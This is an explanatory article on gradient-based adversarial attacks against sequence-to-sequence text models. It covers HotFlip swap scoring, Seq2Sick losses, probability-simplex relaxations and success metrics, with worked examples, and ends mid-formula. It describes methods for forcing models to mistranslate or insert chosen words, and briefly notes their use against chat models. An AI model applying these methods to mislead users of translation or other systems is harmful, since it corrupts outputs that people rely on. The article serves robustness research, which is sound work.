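# Adversarial examples for sequence-to-sequence text models: projected gradient attacks and their causes

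## What is an adversarial example for a model that turns one text into another?

A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model is a neural network that turns one sequence of text into another. The classic use is machine translation, for example from English to German. Another is summarisation, such as turning a news story into a headline. An adversarial example for such a model is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the output badly wrong. Researchers build these examples partly because an attacker could use them to mislead people who rely on a translation system. They also build them because the failures are evidence of what a model has learned, though they disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

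### How a seq2seq model writes

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. It has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and stores a learned vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, set the pattern with a model that translated English into French. Its vocabularies held 160,000 English words and 80,000 French words, and each embedding had 1,000 numbers. One network, the encoder, read the embeddings one by one and compressed the whole sentence into a vector of fixed size. A second network, the decoder, started from that vector and wrote the translation word by word.

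At every step the decoder computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the output vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each one and divides by the total. Whichever token the system picks then goes back into the decoder as part of the input to the next step. So the probability of a whole output $y_1, \dots, y_M$, given an input $x$, is a product of one factor per token:

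$$p(y_1,\dots,y_M \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{M} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The output ends when the decoder produces an end-of-sentence token. Because each factor depends on the tokens before it, one wrong word early in a translation can cause errors throughout the rest.

Both halves of the 2014 model were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and updates a hidden state at each step, so information from the first word has to last through every later update. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention. Attention computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. In the encoder, this connects any two input words in one step, however long the sentence. The decoder still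 writes one token at a time.

A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose the output text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which can miss a better sentence that starts with a slightly less probable word. Checking every possible output is infeasible because, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the number of possible outputs grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output's length. With 32,000 tokens and ten positions, that is about $10^{45}$. Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a small number of partial outputs, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and discards all but the most probable few. The gain over greedy decoding is modest. The best system that Sutskever and colleagues built scored 33.0 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality explained below, when it kept one partial output, and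 34.8 when it kept twelve.

### The attack on images

Adversarial examples first drew wide attention in image classification, where a model assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with label $l$, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible for which $f(x')$ is a different label. In the best-known case, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too faint for a person to notice.

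That picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The attack uses the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is and which training reduces. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attack changes each pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. In the demonstration, $\epsilon$ matched the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

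Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such small changes are enough. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. No single change is visible, but their combined effect grows with the number of pixels, and an image has many.

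A projected gradient attack repeats the step and adds a correction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. $\Pi$ is projection, which moves a point to the nearest permitted one. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a pixel starts at 120. Its permitted range is 112 to 128. If a gradient step moves it to 130, projection moves it back to 128, and the next step starts from there. The permitted images form a small "ball" around the original (strictly a box, since the limit applies to each pixel separately), and the attack raises the loss as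 far as it can without leaving it.

With that limit of 8, the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 95.2% to 32.7% under the one-step attack and to 3.5% under the projected attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the projected attack as the standard benchmark for testing defences. A careful test can be slow, however, because strong attacks can take up to thousands of steps, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports.

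An attacker who computes gradients needs the model's parameters, which is called white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still make an adversarial example on a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network on attacked images to harden it. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack computed with its own gradients, and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy.

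### What changes when the input and output are text

Text causes problems for this recipe at both the input and the output. A pixel can go from 120 to 121, but no word is arbitrarily close to "helps". Embeddings are continuous, so an attacker can compute a gradient for the vector that represents "helps" and shift the vector along it, but the result almost never represents a word. In the English-to-French model, only 160,000 points in a 1,000-dimensional space were words. The *Seq2Sick* attack therefore moves each altered vector to the embedding of a real word, which can move it much farther than the small correction needed in an image attack.

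The attacker also cannot hide the change by spreading it thinly over the whole input, which is what made the sum $\epsilon m n$ so effective for images. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that a reader will generally notice a single changed word or character. Text also has no agreed measure of distance that could limit changes as the pixel ball does for images. Attackers often settle for changing few words, but this does little to guarantee that the meaning survives, since adding one "not" can reverse it. Belinkov and Glass (2018) observed that the difficulty of using gradients on text had turned much of the research towards black-box methods, many of which imitate human errors such as typos.

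A CIFAR10 classifier has ten possible outputs, and an attacker who wants any error can succeed with nine of them. A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every position. The transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" used a vocabulary of about 37,000, shared between English and German. The number of possible output sentences is therefore astronomical, and if an attacker wants one exact sentence, the model may be unable to produce it from any input. Asking only for a different sentence is too easy, because swapping "the" for "a" would count as a success. The interesting attacks have a goal between these two, such as getting one damaging word into an otherwise ordinary output.

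In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) use a hypothetical case to show how much one output word can matter. The English input is "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", and a correct German translation begins "Polizist hilft Demonstranten". If an attack could make the model write "verhaftet" (arrests) instead of "hilft" (helps), a German reader would think the policeman was arresting the protesters, even if the rest of the translation stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues don't give an altered English sentence that produces this change, and whether the case counts as an adversarial example depends on what that sentence is.

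### Scores for similarity and fluency

Attack papers need numbers for how far the input moved and how far the output fell, and most borrow them from machine translation. BLEU compares a text with a reference text by counting shared sequences of words. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it, the calculation starts with the share of single words in the candidate that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" does not help. Writing these four shares as $p_1$ to $p_4$,

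$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, and then it falls off exponentially. Some papers report BLEU from 0 to 1 and others multiply it by 100, which is how the translation scores of 33.0 and 34.8 above came about. Attack papers also use it for two different jobs. Against a reference translation, a low BLEU means a bad output. Between the original input and the altered one, a high BLEU means that the attacker changed little.

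BLEU can give the same score to a substitution that changes a sentence's meaning and one that preserves it. If "helps" is changed to "arrests" in the nine-word policeman sentence, the altered sentence still matches the original in eight of nine single words, six of eight pairs, five of seven triples and four of six four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.75. Changing "helps" to "assists" preserves the meaning but gives the same score, because BLEU depends only on which words match, and in both cases only the second word differs.

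The chrF score compares sequences of characters. It combines precision (how much of the candidate appears in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference appears in the candidate), and the version that Michel and colleagues use gives recall more weight. It penalizes changes of word form less than BLEU does, because BLEU treats "helped" and "helps" as different words, while chrF counts the four letters they share. Like BLEU, it doesn't measure meaning. In the policeman sentence, it even rates "arrests" slightly closer to the original than "assists", because "arrests" contains an "e".

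Perplexity measures something else, namely how predictable a text is to a language model, a model that assigns a probability to each next token. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 100 equally likely tokens. When a seq2seq model scores a translation, the source sentence greatly narrows the choice. Sutskever and colleagues reached a perplexity of 4.7 with a vocabulary of 80,000 words. In work on attacks, perplexity is mostly used to check whether an altered input still reads like normal language. A garbled sentence has high perplexity. "Policeman arrests protesters" is good English and would probably have low perplexity, but that doesn't show that the attacker has kept the original meaning.

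### Three readings of a successful attack

Suppose an attacker changes a word or two of the policeman sentence and the model writes "verhaftet". This may be a model weakness, a failure that remains after the model has been trained on suitable data. For example, the altered input might say "policeman helps demonstrators", and the model might mistranslate it even though the training text contained plenty of similar sentences. Goodfellow and colleagues give this kind of explanation for images, attributing the failures to the near-linear way in which networks compute. They also cite earlier findings that networks with different designs and training samples often misclassify the same altered image, which a quirk of one dataset would not easily explain.

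A dataset weakness is a failure that comes from gaps or accidental patterns in the training data, and that training on different data would remove. If the training text is mostly news, police and protesters may seldom appear together without an arrest, and a model trained on it will tend to produce "verhaftet" on weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in practice. The words their attack inserted and the words it forced into the output tended to occur together in the training data. They thought the model had learned this connection but failed to determine where in the input to focus, and they suggested using a transformer instead. A dataset weakness would explain the observation at least as well, and only retraining on different text could show which explanation is right.

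The model may also have made no mistake. If the altered input says "policeman nabs protesters", then "verhaftet" is the right word and the attacker has only asked for a different translation. Michel and colleagues point out that an evaluation that ignores meaning would accept "he's very friendly" as an adversarial version of "he's very adversarial". They require that the change preserve the input's meaning, so that the original correct output is still correct, and that the model's output lose its meaning. Researchers have to establish whether an example meets these conditions before they can debate the roles of the model and the data, and neither BLEU nor perplexity can establish this.

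## How can a gradient choose a word?

The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding gives a direction in which to move the vector, but an attacker needs a different word. Some attacks move the vectors freely and look up the nearest words at the end. Others start from the list of real words and use the gradient to estimate how each replacement would change the loss. A more recent group of attacks assigns probabilities to the possible words and uses the gradient to adjust them smoothly. The attacker's goal changes the loss but not these methods.

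### Rounding at the end

The simplest method treats embeddings like pixels. The attacker takes gradient steps until the shifted vectors produce the desired output, then rounds each vector to the embedding of the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a summarisation model to force chosen keywords into its output. They attacked 100 sequences from Gigaword, a dataset of news text, and every attack failed after rounding.

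They blame the "curse of dimensionality", the tendency of points in a space with many dimensions to lie far apart. If each coordinate of an embedding could only be "high" or "low", covering every combination on 17 coordinates would take $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, words. The 160,000 English words of the 2014 translation model could therefore cover only 17 of their 1,000 coordinates, even in this crude way. Most of the embedding space is empty, and nothing in gradient descent makes it stop near a word.

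Rounding can then fail in two ways. After a small shift, the original word is still the nearest one, so rounding undoes the attack. After a large shift, the nearest word may be far away, in a direction unrelated to the gradient.

Free optimisation also tends to move every vector in the sentence. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) reports that an earlier attack on classifiers replaced all tokens with their nearest neighbours and produced "word-salad". *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports better results from allowing shifts only towards other real words. The method finds the largest shift in the sentence and replaces that word with the one it shifted towards. In one case, changing "this" to "that" changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Earlier methods with unrestricted shifts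 rarely produced a working adversarial text. Seq2Sick instead moves the vectors back to real words after every step.

### Scoring every possible swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, never leave the set of real texts. Suppose a word has embedding $\mathbf{e}$ and a possible replacement has embedding $\mathbf{e}'$. Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so

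$$L(\mathbf{e}') \approx L(\mathbf{e}) + (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}} L$$

The last term is the estimated change in loss, which serves as the swap's score. It is the dot product of the gradient with the new embedding minus the old. A replacement scores highly if its embedding lies far from the original word's in the direction of increasing loss. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position in the sentence. Scoring each swap then takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

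This example uses the policeman sentence, with invented embeddings of two numbers each. The embedding of "helps" is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is (0.4, −1.0).

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "helps" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| assists | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 |
| stops | (1.5, −0.9) | (0.5, −1.4) | 0.20 + 1.40 = 1.60 |
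| thanks | (0.6, 0.9) | (−0.4, 0.4) | −0.16 − 0.40 = −0.56 |

The attack would choose "stops", but the estimate is least reliable for this candidate. "Stops" lies about 1.5 units from "helps", compared with 0.2 for "assists", and a straight line fits a curved loss worse over a longer distance. "Policeman stops protesters" also has a different meaning from the original, so a German translation without "hilft" would be correct.

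HotFlip writes the same score in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector $\mathbf{x}$ has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the table of embeddings picks out that token's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token $b$ is therefore $\mathbf{e}_b^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{e}} L$. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the score is

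$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

In the example, the derivative is −0.10 for "helps" and 1.50 for "stops", and the difference is again 1.60.

With a vocabulary of 160,000, a nine-word sentence has about 1.4 million possible single-word swaps, and measuring each one exactly would take as many forward passes. Michel and colleagues note that a single matrix multiplication scores them all, with no more computation than an ordinary forward pass needs to compute the logits.

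Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method for classifiers that read text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item changed one classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. The method can also insert or delete a character by treating the change as a series of character replacements, since the later characters of the word shift along. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

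Whole words were much harder to swap. To keep the meaning, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they did not replace function words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. The gradient is useful for finding damaging words, but few of them are near-synonyms of the words they replace.

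They also compared adversarial training on real character flips with training on freely shifted embeddings, which don't correspond to any text. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of inputs against an ordinary character-level classifier, 87.4% after training on shifted embeddings, and 69.3% after training on character flips.

### From one swap to several

One swap is often not enough, and the two swaps with the highest individual scores may not be the best pair. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) applied the method to seq2seq models in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, using three search strategies.

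A one-shot attack computes the gradient once and makes the best-scoring change to every word at the same time. It is fast enough to use during training, but it chooses each change independently of the others. Greedy search makes the single best change in the whole text, computes a new gradient for the altered text, and repeats. Each choice therefore accounts for the earlier ones, but the search never revises them.

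Beam search keeps several partly altered texts and extends each of them. With beam width $b$ and a budget of $r$ changes, it needs on the order of $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes, or about 50 of each for a width of 5 and 10 changes. Measuring the effect of every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou ranked the texts in the beam by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next change. This worked better than HotFlip's original ranking, which added up estimates along the whole path.

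The gradient helps more when the attacker wants to remove a particular word from the translation than when the goal is only to lower translation quality. When the attack altered every word to lower the quality of French-to-English translation, BLEU was 4.74 after insertions chosen using the gradient and 4.85 after random ones. The model was so brittle that almost any error in every word ruined the output. To remove a particular word, the greedy attack needed 1.9 character changes on average in its successful French cases, while random edits needed 7.7.

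To test the linear estimate, the same paper applies the best-scoring flip to every word in each sentence of the German test set and compares the true increase in loss with the sum of the estimates. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the sentences perfectly and 0 that they ranked them no better than chance. If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the estimates would put two randomly chosen sentences in the right order about 72% of the time. That is accurate enough to shortlist candidates but too unreliable to pick the best one. The true increases also varied more widely than the estimates, so an estimate is a poor guide to how much a flip will increase the loss.

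Even this figure may be too high. An attacker has to rank possible swaps within one sentence, but the test compares different sentences, and longer sentences have more flips to add to both totals. The test also covers single characters, which may behave differently from whole words.

The usual remedy is to use the gradient to select candidate tokens, then run the model to compare them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that cause errors when placed before any input in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They took the tokens with the best linear estimates at each position and used beam search to compare them by their true loss. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried projected gradient descent and found that the linear estimate converged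 faster.

Recent work still uses the score, sometimes for purposes other than attack. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) search for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. They draw replacements from the 512 best-scoring tokens and run the model on each resulting text before keeping any. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies greedy swaps to a model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from copying it.

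Restricting the candidates is another way to limit the error. Michel and colleagues tested a version of the attack that allows only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word. The linear estimate is more accurate over short distances, and near neighbours are more likely to have a related meaning. But this version excludes distant words such as "stops", which often do the most damage.

### Turning the choice into probabilities

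A relaxation replaces a yes-or-no choice with a continuous one. At each position, the attacker replaces the one-hot vector with a probability vector $\mathbf{p}$ over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j p_j\,\mathbf{e}_j$. In the earlier example, putting 70% on "helps" and 30% on "stops" gives the vector (1.15, 0.08). No word has this embedding, but the model can still process it, and the attacker can compute a gradient. When every position has all its probability on one token, the input is ordinary text again.

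At that starting point, the derivative with respect to each probability equals the one-hot derivative that HotFlip uses to switch directly to another word. A relaxation instead takes a small step and recomputes the gradient, so the direction of the search can change before the attack selects a word.

A gradient step can break the rules that probabilities must not be negative and must add up to 1. The vectors that obey both rules form the probability simplex, and a projected gradient attack projects the result of each step back onto it. The standard method adds the same number to every entry and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the total is 1. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that this method is correct. For example, if a step ends at (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), which adds up to 1.3, the number is −0.2. Adding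 it gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.3), and setting the negative entry to zero gives the projection, (0.7, 0.3, 0).

Setting the negative entry to zero and dividing by the total would give about (0.64, 0.36, 0), which is also a valid probability vector but lies slightly farther from the starting point. Most of the computation in the exact method goes into sorting the entries to find out which stay positive, and this is fast even for a large vocabulary. The projection also removes weak candidates altogether, which is useful.

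Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) avoid this projection in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*. They multiply each probability by $\exp(-\eta g)$, where $g$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size, then divide by the total. This keeps every probability positive and their sum at 1. Researchers now also use relaxations of this kind to attack chat models.

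Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use random sampling instead of projection. Their attack gives every token $j$ at every position $i$ an unrestricted score $\Theta_{i,j}$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Drawing a definite word from these probabilities would block the gradient, so the attack draws a blurred one:

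$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

The $g_{i,j}$ are random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution. If we add this noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest result, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. The formula replaces picking the highest with a softmax, which has a gradient. Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates the weight on the token with the highest noisy score. If two tokens' noisy scores differ by 1, the leading token gets 73% of their combined weight at $T = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $T = 0.1$.

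The attack adjusts the scores for 100 steps to lower its average loss over such samples. The loss includes a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability and another for departing from the original meaning, measured by a similarity score based on a language model's internal vectors. Because a low loss on blurred words does not guarantee a low loss on real ones, the attack then draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one that fools the target. On a dataset of news stories, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%.

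Some of these successes are doubtful. In one example, the classifier judged how a statement about pesticide limits relates to a rule that concentrations should not exceed certain official values. The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer went from contradiction to entailment. Guo and colleagues present the edit as preserving most of the meaning, but it removes the negation, and the new answer is arguably correct.

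The method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also needs a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the sentence. For a 30-token sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 960,000 scores, most of them for tokens the attack will never use.

### A seq2seq model that reads programs

Computer code allows a cleaner test, because some edits are certain to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, attacked a seq2seq model that reads the body of a function and writes a name for it. Their attack may rename variables, parameters and fields, rewrite "true" and "false" as equivalent expressions, or insert print statements and code that has no effect. (A print statement does add to what the program prints, but the attack worked almost as well at five sites without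 this option.)

The attacker has to decide where to edit and which token to put there. Srikant and colleagues give each decision its own variable. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has an entry for every site in the program $\mathcal{P}$, equal to 1 if the attack edits that site and 0 if it does not. The one-hot vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ names the new token for site $i$. The altered program is

$$\mathcal{P}' = (1 - \mathbf{z})\cdot\mathcal{P} + \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}, \qquad \textstyle\sum_i z_i \le k$$

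where $k$ is the largest number of sites that the attack may edit. The relaxation lets all these entries take any value between 0 and 1. After each gradient step, the attack projects every $\mathbf{u}_i$ onto the probability simplex. The rule for $\mathbf{z}$ is looser, since its entries may add up to less than $k$. The projection first limits each entry to the range from 0 to 1, and lowers them further only if their total exceeds the budget. At the end, the attack treats the entries as probabilities and samples a real program.

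The attack worked better when it alternated between improving the sites and improving the tokens instead of changing both together. Smoothing, which averages the loss over ten slightly shifted copies of the current solution, also helped because the original loss was too jagged for its gradient to be reliable. The comparison attack chose its sites at random and used gradients only to choose the tokens. Success is the share of output tokens that became wrong, measured only on functions that the model had originally named perfectly.

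| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random sites, optimised tokens | 19.9% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 33.2% |
| Both optimised, alternating | 23.2% | 43.5% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| Both optimised, alternating, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% | 29.1% | 40.5% |

The "52% improvement" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 19.9% to 30.3% on Python with one site. Choosing the site accounts for about three of those ten percentage points and smoothing for the other seven. In one function, the unsmoothed attack renamed the parameter "a" to "copies", and the model still wrote the correct name, "call". With smoothing, the attack chose "datetime" instead, and the model wrongly wrote "create".

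Random edits had no effect here, but random typos nearly destroyed the character-level model's translations. The number of edits probably explains part of the difference, since the attack on programs changed at most five sites, while the typos affected every word.

One possible cause lies in the dataset. Programmers tend to choose variable names that hint at what a function does, and the model may rely too heavily on those hints. Srikant and colleagues tested this by replacing variable and parameter names in the training data with placeholders, but their strongest one-site attack on Python still succeeded 31.4% of the time. The placeholders may have introduced a different weakness, since real names would then be unfamiliar to the model. Adversarial training helped more: training on their own attack cut its one-site success rate from 30.3% to 13.8%, while training on the attack with random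 sites cut it to 19.1%.

### Cost, number of edits and error

| Method | Computing cost | Edits at once | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding at the end | One forward and one backward pass per step, then one search for the nearest words | Every word | The nearest word may be far from the optimised vector |
| Swap scoring | One forward and one backward pass to score all single swaps, and again after each greedy edit | One per gradient, or every word in a one-shot attack | The loss may curve between the old word and the new one |
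| Relaxation | Many forward and backward passes, a number for every token at every position, then sampling | Every word | The loss on a mixture of words may differ from the loss on any one of them |

The errors differ in how easily an attacker can repair them. A swap produces a real text, so one forward pass corrects a bad estimate before the search continues. With a relaxation, the attacker finds the errors only after sampling real words, but can draw a hundred samples and keep the best. Rounding produces a single text at the end, so the attacker has no other candidates to try if it fails. The advantage of a relaxation over greedy search is that it can compare many edits at once instead of fixing them one by one.

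*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier et al., 2023) compares three attacks on the same English-to-French transformer. Replacing important words with near neighbours took 1.45 seconds per sentence and cut the translation's BLEU score by more than half for 36% of sentences. A Gumbel-softmax relaxation took 7.66 seconds, including 4.75 seconds to draw and test 100 samples, and did the same for 72% of sentences. Seq2Sick, which searches for real words at every step, took 38.85 seconds and did so for 28%.

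These success rates overstate the relaxation's advantage. Sadrizadeh and colleagues had to adapt Seq2Sick to a goal it was not designed for, and their own attack kept whichever of its 100 samples lowered BLEU most. A large drop in BLEU also does not always mean a mistranslation. In an English-to-German example, the relaxation changed "working group" to "working Players", and the model copied "Migration and Integration Working Players" into the German sentence as if it were a name, which a human translator might well have done too.

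## What counts as success when the output can be any sentence?

An attacker can judge an output by whether a chosen word appears in it, or by how far its BLEU score has fallen, but neither measure has a useful gradient. Suppose the model gives "hilft" a probability of 45% and "verhaftet" 40%. A small change to the input that moves these figures to 43% and 42% leaves the output unchanged, although the attack has nearly succeeded. The logits and probabilities do change smoothly, so gradient attacks optimize a loss computed from them. They then check the actual output against a separate success criterion, and an attack that does well on either the loss or the criterion can still do badly on the other.

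### Making the reference translation less likely

The broadest goal is a worse translation of any kind. In their work on character-level translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues maximise the ordinary training loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the reference translation. Michel and colleagues maximise a different sum:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

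Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered input, and each term concerns the next reference word, assuming the decoder has written the earlier ones correctly. Both losses work even with a large vocabulary. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one word raises that of others, and this attacker does not care which.

If the probability of a reference word falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the training loss rises by 2.30 and Michel and colleagues' loss by less than 0.10. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the two increases are swapped. An attack on the training loss can therefore keep raising it through a word that the model already gets wrong, while Michel and colleagues' loss directs the attack towards words that the model still gives high probability. Neither loss indicates when the output changes, and greedy decoding still writes the reference word when its probability is 0.90.

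### Removing or replacing one word

In 2017 Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and the mistake led to a wrongful arrest. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite the case to argue that some errors are much worse than others, since "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong but harmless. Their attack therefore targets a single word. It can remove a word from the translation, such as a name or a "not", by maximising the loss on that word alone, or replace it by minimising the loss on the new word.

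These attacks should leave the rest of the translation intact, so the test of success compares the result with a perfect attack:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T,\,T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T,\,T_{p})} \ge \alpha$$

$T$ is the original translation, $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the translation after the attack, and $T_p$ is $T$ with only the one word changed. In one German-to-English case, the attack turned "feminist" into "ruin" and changed nothing else, for a ratio of 1.00. In another, "competition" became "throwaway planet", for a ratio of 0.70. The second attack succeeds if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and fails if it is 0.8, so Ebrahimi and colleagues plot the success rate against $\alpha$ instead of giving one number. The formula needs a separate check that the original word is gone, since an unchanged translation would pass at any $\alpha$ up to 1.

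An attack that tries to replace a word in the translation cannot produce most of the words in a large vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used the $n$th most likely word at that position as the target. The success rate fell by a factor of more than ten when they changed the target from the second most likely word to the hundredth.

### A different word in every place

The *Seq2Sick* attack has two losses, both based on gaps between logits. The non-overlapping attack tries to change the output word at every position. Let $s_t$ be the original word at position $t$, and let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the logit of word $y$ at that position once the attacker has altered the input. The loss, which the attack minimises, is

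$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y\neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

Each term is the original word's score minus the highest score among the other words. It is positive while the original word scores highest and negative once another word scores higher. The margin $\epsilon$ sets a floor of $-\epsilon$, below which a term cannot fall. Losses with such a floor are called hinge losses.

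Take an invented vocabulary of four words and an output of two, "Polizist hilft" ("policeman helps"), with these logits:

| Position | Polizist | hilft | verhaftet | Demonstranten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

At position 1, "Polizist" leads "Demonstranten" by 2.5. At position 2, "hilft" leads "verhaftet" by 0.8, so the loss is 3.3. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the term for each position can't fall below −1. If the attack then puts "Demonstranten" 3.0 ahead of "Polizist" at position 1, that term is −1 instead of −3.0, and the loss is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The attack can now lower the loss further only at position 2, where "hilft" still leads. Without the floor, it could keep lowering the loss by widening the lead it already has at position 1.

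Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but their loss and their test of success compare only words in the same position. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, implements the formula in the same way. In one *Seq2Sick* example, the original translation is "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("a child in the water"). The attacked output still contains "Wasser", but one position later, so the attack counts as a success. In a summarisation example, "Asia's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world". The two share "a", "the" and "world", all in different positions.

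A single extra word at the start of a sentence can be enough to meet the criterion, because it shifts every later word by one position. An output with nothing wrong in it can therefore count as a successful attack, while a badly wrong one can fail to count because a single "the" stayed in its original position.

### Keywords in any place

A targeted keyword attack tries to make chosen words appear anywhere in the output. For a single keyword $k$, the *Seq2Sick* loss is

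$$L = \min_{t}\;\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y\neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

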